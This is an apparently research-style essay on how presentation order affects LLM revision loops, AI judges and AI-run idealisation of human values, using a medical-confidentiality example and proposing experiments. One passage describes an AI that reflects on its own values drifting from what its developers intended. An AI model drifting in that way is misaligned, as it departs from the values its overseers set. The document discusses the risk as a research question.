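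### Why revised documents are harder to combine than votes

Averaging over orders works for verdicts, such as a critic approving a policy in 70 of 120 orders, but not for revised documents. If a revision loop is run in 120 different orders, a person or a model must choose one of the 120 resulting documents or merge them, and that step also has an order.

A model's choice from a list can be very unstable. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model chose among eight candidate database queries, then chose again after they were reshuffled. It picked the same candidate 19.0% of the time, compared with 12.6% for random choice. Voting over several orders within smaller groups raised this to only 29.0%. Several queries may have been equally good, in which case the inconsistency did little harm, but policies that differ in their values are not interchangeable. Longer lists may also bias the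 choice. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices moved toward the start of the list as the number of options grew, even when the numbering ran backwards.

Scoring each draft separately prevents the order of the drafts from affecting their scores. *DeciForm* (2026) describes a model that evaluates candidates in separate branches, so reordering them changes the order of the scores but not their values. But the critic cannot compare two drafts directly, and it still reads its scoring criteria in some order.

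Merging has the same difficulty. To build their constitutions, Bell and colleagues grouped similar principles and had GPT-4.1 summarise the five most typical ones in each group. The model had to read those five in some order. In an example from *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a model that combined five other models' answers did better when the strongest contributors came last. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no consistent position effect when two models summarised 500 or 1,000 public comments. That test looked for an average trend across positions, which could miss effects on individual summaries. Any one comment among 1,000 also matters less than any one of three disputed drafts.

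Voting on each clause would avoid a summarising model, but it can produce a policy that contradicts itself. Suppose three drafts take these positions:

| | Serious danger justifies reporting | Blackouts are a serious danger | Report the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Draft 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each draft is consistent, but a majority vote on each point accepts both reasons for reporting and rejects the conclusion. It may be better to average before any text is written. Critics could vote, over many orders, on which changes to make, and a model could then write one revision with the chosen changes. The process that produces the list of proposed changes could still have an order effect of its own.

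### An experiment on order across rounds

An experiment could directly test whether repeated revision enlarges or removes order effects, but it could not cover every possible sequence of orders. Five principles have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Choosing any of these orders in each round gives 120³ = 1,728,000 sequences over three rounds and about 4 × 10⁴¹ over twenty.

A random sample of 100 paths is enough to estimate the share of final policies that allow reporting with a standard error of at most five percentage points, however many paths exist. A sample of that size is less suited to finding rare failures, since it has a 37% chance of missing an outcome that occurs on 1% of paths.

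*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tests single answers for order dependence by presenting each question in its original order, in reverse and in six random orders, all as independent requests. A revision loop could be tested in the same way. Every run would start from the same five principles and the same arguments about medical confidentiality. In each round, the model would apply the principles one at a time, writing a critique and a revision for each. Only the order of the principles would vary between runs. A second experiment could vary the arguments.

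| Condition | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 20 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original order | Original order | 100 |
| Reversed | Reversed order | Reversed order | 100 |
| Random | Random order | New random order each round | 20 sequences, 10 runs each |
| Original first | Original order | Random orders | 100 |
| Reversed first | Reversed order | The same random orders | 100 |

The last two conditions isolate what happens to an early order effect, because everything after the first round follows the same sequences.

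The researcher would measure both the text of each policy and the behaviour it produces. A separate model, without knowing the condition, would rate each policy from −1 (always keep the secret) to 1 (always report) and list its exceptions, and people would check a sample. At rounds 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, a fresh model would receive the policy as its system prompt and answer 50 dilemmas not used in the revision, each presented with its options in both orders. The experiment would take about 420,000 model calls, less than a third of the number of answers Huang collected for the yes/no experiment.

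In the random condition, two variances help separate the effect of order from noise. W is the variance among runs with the same sequence of orders, and V is the variance among the averages of the 20 sequences. With ten runs per sequence, noise alone would make V about W/10, so V − W/10 estimates the variance due to order. If W = 0.09 and V = 0.02, the estimate is 0.011, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10 on the stance scale.

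Twenty sequences may be too few. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) averaged a measure of text diversity over random orders. It found that similar cases were ranked wrongly when it used few orders, and it used 50 to 100. A large spread need not change a conclusion. For two collections in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), scores varied across ten orders by more than the average gap between two systems, yet no order changed which system led. The researcher should therefore also state how often the policy's answer on reporting changes with the order.

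The meaning of growth or decay depends on the conditions being compared.

| Gap over the rounds | Fixed against reversed | Original first against reversed first |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | Pushes accumulate, or the loop reinforces early differences | The loop reinforces early differences |
| Shrinks | Later rounds overcorrect, or order matters less as the text settles | The early effect fades |
| Stays the same | Each round starts afresh and repeats the same bias | The early effect persists in full |

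For example, with a carry-over of 0.8 and a one-round effect of 0.05, the gap between the fixed and reversed conditions would grow from 0.10 to 0.49 by round 20. The gap between the last two conditions would shrink from 0.10 to about 0.001. A researcher who made only one of these comparisons could conclude that repetition enlarges order effects or that it removes them, depending on which comparison they made.

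The spread within each order may also change. If that spread and the gap between orders both triple, repetition has enlarged the order effect, but order explains no more of the variation than it did at the start. Averages can hide a loop with two attractors, so the researcher should plot all the final policies. If no gap appears, the researcher should check that the experiment can detect a change in policy, for example by adding a condition that changes the stated priority of a principle and should therefore change the policy.

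*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that the changes in repeatedly rewritten text shrank exponentially to a small residual level. Even if every run of a revision loop settled in this way, runs with different orders could settle on different policies, so shrinking edits would not show whether order affects the result.

If a gap persists, the researcher could test whether it depends on the earlier conversation or only on the current draft. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* separated the influence of earlier dialogue from that of the draft by holding the current draft and feedback fixed. Similarly, a fresh model could take over the loop at round ten with only the latest draft. If the gap remained, the draft would be enough to sustain it, and if it vanished, the earlier conversation must have helped.

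### Consistent answers that are wrong

A loop could show no order effect in this experiment and still produce bad principles. For example, in a test by Cheng and colleagues, one of the three models, LLaVA, described the people in 96 photographs after seeing four examples. The unordered design with training raised the number of photographs that received the same description in every order from 20 to 95. But average accuracy fell from 25.9% to 17.7%, and at least 78 descriptions were wrong in every order.

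Agreement over repeated runs can mislead in the same way. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its score exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 92.3%, but Llama's scores matched human ratings less well. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a judge as robust to position only if it is right in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of seven judges on that measure, tested on 245 difficult pairs. Yet when the worse answer left out an important qualification, Claude chose the better answer only 59.2% of the time. A critic with this weakness could approve a policy that had lost its exception for imminent danger, whichever draft came first.

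Adding more judges provides less protection when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the usual formula, n/(1 + 0.21(n − 1)), adding more such judges would never raise that figure above about five. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes.

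Order tests are still useful despite this objection. If a question has a right answer, a judge that changes its verdict when the order is reversed must be wrong in one of the two orders, so a failed test reveals a fault. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* therefore treats insensitivity to order as necessary but not sufficient for reliable aggregation.

The experiment could look for consistent errors by adding cases with clear answers. Some runs could start with a principle that requires doctors to hide a fatal diagnosis from patients who ask about it, or with a draft that has no exception for imminent danger. The researcher would count how often the loop repaired the fault under each order. Some of the held-out dilemmas could also come in two versions that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the patient has stopped driving, to check that the revised policy still leads to different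 answers when that fact changes.

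## What order dependence means for AI-run idealisation of values

If an arbitrary order distorts a hospital's confidentiality policy, people can compare the policy with their values and correct it. Order effects are harder to correct in idealisation, because the values people would hold after reflection are supposed to be the standard for correcting other judgments. If that standard itself depends on an arbitrary order, it is unclear what people could use to correct it.

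### Three proposals

The philosopher John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium as a method of moral reasoning in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the method starts from considered judgments, which are the moral judgments people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose. A person then looks for principles that fit and explain these judgments. If a principle and a judgment conflict, either can change. For example, someone may accept the principle "never reveal what a patient says in confidence" and also feel sure that a doctor should report a patient who has blackouts and still drives. They must then amend the principle or give up the judgment. The process continues until principles and judgments agree.

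In the wide version of the method, which Rawls favoured, a person considers every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish. Real reflection therefore stops early, so order affects which arguments a person considers as well as how they interpret them. Someone with time for 20 out of 100 arguments will read a different 20 if the list is reordered.

Rawls also suggested discarding judgments that people make hesitantly. This could remove many order effects, since order most affects judgments between nearly tied options, but a model's apparent confidence is a poor filter unless it persists across balanced questions. Discarding hesitant judgments can also exclude good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in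 it. The filter would remove the judgments most likely to change that person's mind.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an extremely powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. An AI that knows this can infer that Fred would choose box B if he knew it too.

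Moral questions require much longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky named three things that make the result less trustworthy: spread (how unpredictable the outcome is), muddle (how much the person's wishes contradict each other) and distance (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now).

Order effects would show up as spread only if the AI simulated more than one order. Suppose Fred would end up favouring reporting the driver under half of the possible orders and silence under the rest. An AI that always simulated the same order would get the same answer each time and find no spread. It would then act confidently on a value that Fred would hold under only half of the orders.

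An AI that combines different people's values must also choose an order. It could look for agreement among people's present wishes and then extrapolate the result, or extrapolate each person's wishes separately and then look for agreement. A commenter in the forum discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* preferred to look for agreement first, arguing that agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates.

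The two procedures can give very different results. Suppose one person's stance on reporting is 0.30, another's is −0.10, and reflection follows the self-reinforcing rule used earlier, s(t+1) = tanh(2s(t)). Averaging first gives 0.10, which reflection then moves to about 0.96, or almost complete support for reporting. Reflecting first moves the two people to about 0.96 and −0.96, which average to zero.

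The long reflection is a proposal that humanity as a whole first make the world reasonably safe from catastrophe, then take a long time, perhaps many generations, to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Order effects would come from history, such as which moral questions a society takes up first and which institutions it builds for debating the rest. AI could supply arguments during such a period or simulate how it might go.

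### Modelling people's reflection and revising an AI's own values

An AI can idealise human values by predicting how people would reflect, or it can reflect on its own values. Order effects mean something different in each case.

When an AI simulates a person's reflection, the simulated person considers arguments in some order. If that order would change the real person's conclusion, an accurate simulation should reproduce the effect. But the AI also reads its evidence about the person, such as interviews and past choices, in some order. That order should not affect the conclusion, because the person is the same whichever interview comes first in the prompt.

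A researcher could tell these effects apart with two tests. The first would shuffle the interviews but keep the order in which the simulated person considers the arguments fixed, and the second would shuffle the arguments but keep the interviews fixed. If the results changed in the first test, the AI would be making an error. If they changed in the second, the AI might be correctly predicting how order would affect the person, or it might be attributing its own sensitivity to order to them. To find out which, the researcher would need some real people to consider the arguments in different orders.

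People can also object to a prediction about themselves. Yudkowsky calls a result short-distance if the person would readily agree with it after hearing an explanation. This agreement is a useful check, but the explanation also has to present its reasons in some order. The agreement is better evidence if it doesn't depend on the order the AI chose.

When an AI revises its own values, there is no separate person against whom the result can be checked. The forum note *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* describes how an AI that reflects on its values and tries to make them consistent might end up with simpler values that differ from the ones its developers intended. For example, rules against stealing and against cheating on a spouse might become a general rule against harming other people. The note does not treat this drift as a real problem in current models,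 but it recommends that researchers start measuring it.

Order could matter because a generalisation depends on the cases it starts from. An AI that first examines the cases of stealing and cheating may settle on a rule about harm. If it starts with cheating and lying instead, it may settle on a rule about honesty and later interpret stealing as a form of deception. The two rules agree on all three cases but disagree on harmless lies and on injuries that involve no deception.

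### When a model comments on its own constitution

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) compares Constitutional AI with Rawls's method. Both go back and forth between principles and particular cases. In Constitutional AI, however, the model revises its answers to fit a fixed constitution. Brophy argues that a bad result in a particular case should also be able to lead to a change in the principles.

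One way to do this would be to ask the model for feedback on its constitution. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give the model's approval. Training a model on a constitution encourages it to accept its principles, so it might approve of them even if they were bad. A specific criticism can be more useful because people can check it themselves. If the criticism is that two clauses give opposite instructions about the driver with blackouts, anyone can read the clauses and see whether they do.

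To test a model's preference between two versions of a clause, the developer could show the current text and a proposed amendment in both orders, and swap the labels "current" and "proposed" in some trials. If the preference follows the position or the label, it is not a reason to amend the clause. The developer could also ask models trained on different constitutions to compare those constitutions. If each model prefers its own, their approval probably reflects their training more than the merits of the text.

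### The argument from arbitrariness

On one view, there is no independent moral truth for reflection to discover, and a person's idealised values have authority because careful reflection would produce them. Suppose a person could reflect carefully on the same arguments in two different orders, neither better than the other, and reach different values. The two sets of values would be equally good candidates for what the person would value after reflection. Neither could then have authority merely because reflection produced it, and choosing between them would require some further reason.

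More information would not necessarily provide that reason. Two people might know exactly how likely the driver is to crash and how many patients would stop confiding in their doctors, yet still disagree about whether secrecy or safety matters more.

The order a person would choose after reflection may also depend on the order of that reflection. Someone who hears about road deaths first and comes to value safety above secrecy may conclude that road deaths were the right place to start, while someone who first hears about patients who hid their illnesses may come to approve of that starting point instead. If the person would approve of either order after following it, we cannot use that approval to choose between the resulting sets of values.

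People who believe in an independent moral truth can avoid the argument by treating reflection as evidence about that truth and order effects as measurement errors. Averaging over many orders should reduce these errors, but it would not remove a bias that all the orders share.

The argument also assumes that different orders can lead to different final values. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a forum comment from 2013, notes that nobody knows whether a given person's moral judgments would ever settle. They might settle on different conclusions depending on the order of the arguments, or keep changing as the person revisited earlier arguments.

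Baumgaertner and Lassiter studied this with a computer simulation in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). In their model, a case is a list of features that are either present or absent. A principle consists of a typical case and a tolerance, which is the share of features in which other cases may differ from the typical one. Each agent considers one case at a time. When its intuition about a case conflicts with its principle, it can suppress the intuition, change the typical case, change the tolerance or postpone the decision.

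A small example shows how order can matter under these rules. Suppose an agent's principle is that doctors should report a patient when the danger is serious, the danger is imminent and the patient refuses to stop. The tolerance allows one of these features to be missing, and the agent resolves conflicts by adjusting the tolerance. It then considers two cases in which the patient is willing to stop:

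- In the minor case, the danger is imminent but not serious, and the agent has no intuition about it.
- In the grave case, the danger is serious but not imminent, and the agent's intuition is that the doctor should report it.

| Order | Verdict on the minor case | Verdict on the grave case | Features that may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor case first | Keep the secret | Keep the secret | One |
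| Grave case first | Report | Report | Two |

If the minor case comes first, the agent decides on secrecy because two features are missing. When it reaches the grave case, it wants to widen the tolerance, but that would reverse its verdict on the minor case, and agents in the model can't reopen a case. The agent therefore has to give up its intuition. If the grave case comes first, the agent widens the tolerance, and the wider principle then covers the minor case too.

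Baumgaertner and Lassiter did not let agents reopen cases, because this restriction made it easier for each agent to reach an equilibrium. Order may therefore matter less for people who are willing to reconsider. But in the simulations, a shared order did not guarantee agreement. Ten agents reflected separately, and the researchers varied what the agents had in common, including their starting principle, their intuitions and the order of cases. All ten reached the same equilibrium only in very limited circumstances. One reason is that agents can resolve the same conflict in different ways, and an early choice restricts later ones.

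The simulation shows that two agents can start from the same principle, follow the method correctly and still end up with different principles. It cannot show how often real reflection would diverge, because the simulated agents are much simpler than people or language models.

### Three runs that partly agree

There are several ways to respond to the argument without giving up on idealisation. A hypothetical example shows what each would mean in practice. Three runs of a reflection procedure consider the same arguments about medical confidentiality in different orders and reach these conclusions:

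| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a doctor sell patients' secrets? | No | No | No |
| Should a doctor report the driver with blackouts? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should a doctor warn a patient's sister about an inherited disease, against the patient's wishes? | Yes | Only if it is treatable | No |

One option is to keep only the principles that survive every order. This gives a clear rule against selling secrets and no rule about the driver. The doctor still has to do something about the driver, and if breaking confidence requires an explicit rule, the doctor will stay silent. That is Run 3's answer, which the other two runs rejected. This procedure therefore needs a default for cases the surviving principles don't cover, and the choice of default can matter more than those principles.

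Unanimity also becomes harder as the number of runs grows. If each run independently has a 95% chance of producing a principle, that principle has an 86% chance of appearing in all of three runs but only a 0.6% chance of appearing in all of 100. Requiring agreement in 90% of runs would avoid this problem, but someone would have to justify the threshold.

The runs may agree more about what to rule out than about what to do. All three give different answers about the sister, but they might all forbid the doctor to tell her employer. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should need less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to bring one about, though he was unsure whether this rule belonged in its initial design. The rule would let an AI act on prohibitions the runs share, but preventing things can still do harm if those prohibitions are wrong.

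**One option is to combine the results of many runs.** A majority of the three runs end in favour of reporting the driver, but this is weak evidence about the full set of orders. Even if the orders were evenly divided, at least two of three runs would end that way half the time. Several hundred runs would give a much better estimate.

Even a precise estimate would depend on how someone divided up the arguments. With one argument on each side, half of all random orders end with the argument for reporting. If someone splits that argument into three parts, three quarters of random orders end with one of them. A model that favours whatever comes last would then support reporting more often, although nobody added a new reason. Averaging over orders removes the influence of any single order, but the list of arguments can still favour one side.

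The result can also depend on the voting rule. If each run votes for its own answer about the sister, there is a three-way tie. But if Runs 1 and 3 both have "only if it is treatable" as their second choice, that answer beats each of the others two to one in a head-to-head vote. The runs could instead assess one another's reasoning and give less weight to obviously flawed reasoning, but the procedure would still need a rule for counting the assessments.

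One response to order dependence is to accept several results as permissible. In ordinary life, someone might become a nurse or a teacher and have good reason to be satisfied either way. Yudkowsky took a similar view of his own proposal. He acknowledged that different initial designs might lead to different stable outcomes, and that even a bird outside the programmers' window might affect the future. He was willing to accept any of several outcomes, provided each was good to live in.

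That condition requires a standard for what counts as good enough. A hospital's managers might regard Run 3's policy as permissible, while the family of someone killed by the driver might not. If all three policies meet the standard, the AI should describe each as something people could endorse after reflection, rather than as what they would value. An individual could then choose among them. For a policy that applies to everyone, people would need a fair way to choose, such as a vote, which would give the policy part of its authority.

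One response to order dependence is to prefer some orders to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a "directed" form of reflective equilibrium, which puts cases in a deliberate sequence. There can be good reasons to choose a particular sequence, such as putting statistics on how often drivers with blackouts crash before a vivid account of one crash. If Runs 1 and 2 began with the vivid account and Run 3 began with the statistics, there would be some reason to trust Run 3 even though the other two agreed on a different result.

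The designer should choose such a rule before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the order that led to the answer they wanted. A reasonable rule will usually still allow many orders. For example, with four facts and six moral arguments, a rule that puts all the facts first allows 4! × 6! = 17,280 of the 3,628,800 possible orders.

Another option is to rank the results instead of the orders. Brophy describes a standard defence of reflective equilibrium, on which people can compare rival equilibria by their scope, explanatory power, fit with the evidence and simplicity, much as scientists compare theories. In the example, Run 3 has the simplest policy, which is never to break confidence, but Run 2's policy may fit more of people's considered judgments. These criteria could rule out a result that does worse on all of them, but they do not determine how much weight to give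 simplicity relative to fit.

**Leave disputed matters open.** Yudkowsky wanted the AI to preserve people's options where their future choices were unpredictable, and to stop or ask for help instead of guessing when the uncertainty was too great. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a way to record unresolved questions in a constitution for a national AI model, which citizens would help to write and revise. Each provision would have one of three labels:

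- **Settled:** deliberation has produced a text to which nobody has a material objection.
- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith after informed deliberation. The disagreement has to be about values rather than facts, and has to follow a social group instead of being scattered among individuals. The constitution prints a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who proposed each and why.
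- **Underdetermined:** the constitution deliberately leaves the question for later interpretation, for example because the law differs between the countries where the model operates.

The rule against selling secrets would probably be settled. Disagreement between runs of one model does not meet the criteria for marking the question about the driver as contested. Run 3 differs because the list was shuffled, which does not make it representative of any group. If patients' organisations favour silence and road-safety organisations favour reporting, the provision is contested because of their disagreement. If almost everyone agrees that the doctor should report, the disagreement between runs is a fault in the procedure, and marking the provision as contested would present that fault as a public controversy.

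Disagreement between runs can still be a good reason to find out what people think. A single run would not have shown that the arguments about the driver might support either answer.

Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model could handle a contested provision by describing the range of reasonable positions, following the main version unless a particular setting calls for another, or leaving the decision to a human. In the driver's case, the last option returns the question to the doctor, who may have to answer it before the patient next drives. Leaving a question open works better when the decision can wait, and the long reflection is partly an attempt to ensure that more decisions can.

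### How human judges compare

People are also sensitive to order, so an AI procedure with order effects might still improve on human reflection. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this sensitivity from debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. The hope is that a true answer will be easier to defend than a false one. A person who reflects with the help of AI-written arguments would be in a similar position to the judge.

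The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and each spoke three times. In most debates, one side used a persuasive technique, such as technical jargon or flawed reasoning. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The formulas for stance and position bias give a lean of 0.63 + 0.41 − 1 = 0.04 toward the correct side and 0.63 − 0.41 = 0.22 toward the first speaker, so on these figures, speaking first helped a side much more than being right did.

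The evidence for an order effect is weaker than the gap suggests, because the speaking order never changed within a story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the difference, but that calculation treats the participants' choices as independent and does not account for differences between the stories. If two of the stories were easier than the others, there would be a one in six chance that the correct side spoke first in both. Order was also not among the study's hypotheses. Repeating the experiment with each story in both orders would show how much of the gap is due to order.

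The persuasive techniques are a separate matter, since the researchers gave them to each side in every story. The techniques moved choices toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used one, and 48% of their choices favoured that side, compared with 63% for other participants. Noticing the technique may have protected them, or they may have looked for faults in an argument they already found unconvincing.

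The criminal-case experiment by Bessis and colleagues gives firmer evidence of order effects in people, because it varied the order directly. Its human participants favoured the later evidence, whereas Liu's seemed to favour the first speaker, so the direction of the effect may depend on the task in people too. GPT-5.2 showed a smaller effect, so a model can be less sensitive to order than people are.

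The two experiments are a reasonable comparison for quick judgments. But they provide little evidence about how order would affect the lengthy reflection Rawls and Yudkowsky had in mind, because neither gave people weeks to reflect or asked them to go back over the arguments and reconsider.

### Whether it is enough to be better than people

When someone asks an AI for help with a moral decision and remains free to reject its conclusion, it may be enough for the AI to make that person less sensitive to order. Requiring that no order effects remain could rule out useful help.

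The comparison changes when one AI reflects on behalf of many people. Suppose order shifts the stances of 1,000 people by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average shift is only about 0.006. Now suppose an AI is half as sensitive to order, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but it runs once and its answer applies to everyone. The typical error in the collective result is then about 16 times as large.

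People's errors are not always independent, because a school curriculum or a political campaign can present arguments to millions of people in the same order. An AI's developer can also run the procedure in many orders, which would remove much of the AI's disadvantage. But the example shows why an AI that outperforms the average person on a test of order effects could still do worse than a large group of people.

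We can also reasonably expect more of an AI because it is easier to test. A developer can restart a model and present the same arguments in a different order as often as the budget allows, whereas a person can't be made to forget the arguments they have already heard. Anyone who presents the result of an AI's reflection as what people would value could at least report how often the result changed with the order.

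How much order dependence is acceptable also depends on whether people can reverse the decision later. A hospital can revise its policy on reporting patients if the reflection behind it proves unreliable. If a decision is irreversible, such as permanently fixing the values of a very powerful AI, the alternative to relying on an AI's reflection may be to wait rather than to rely on human reflection now. It would therefore not be enough for the AI to be less sensitive to order than people are.
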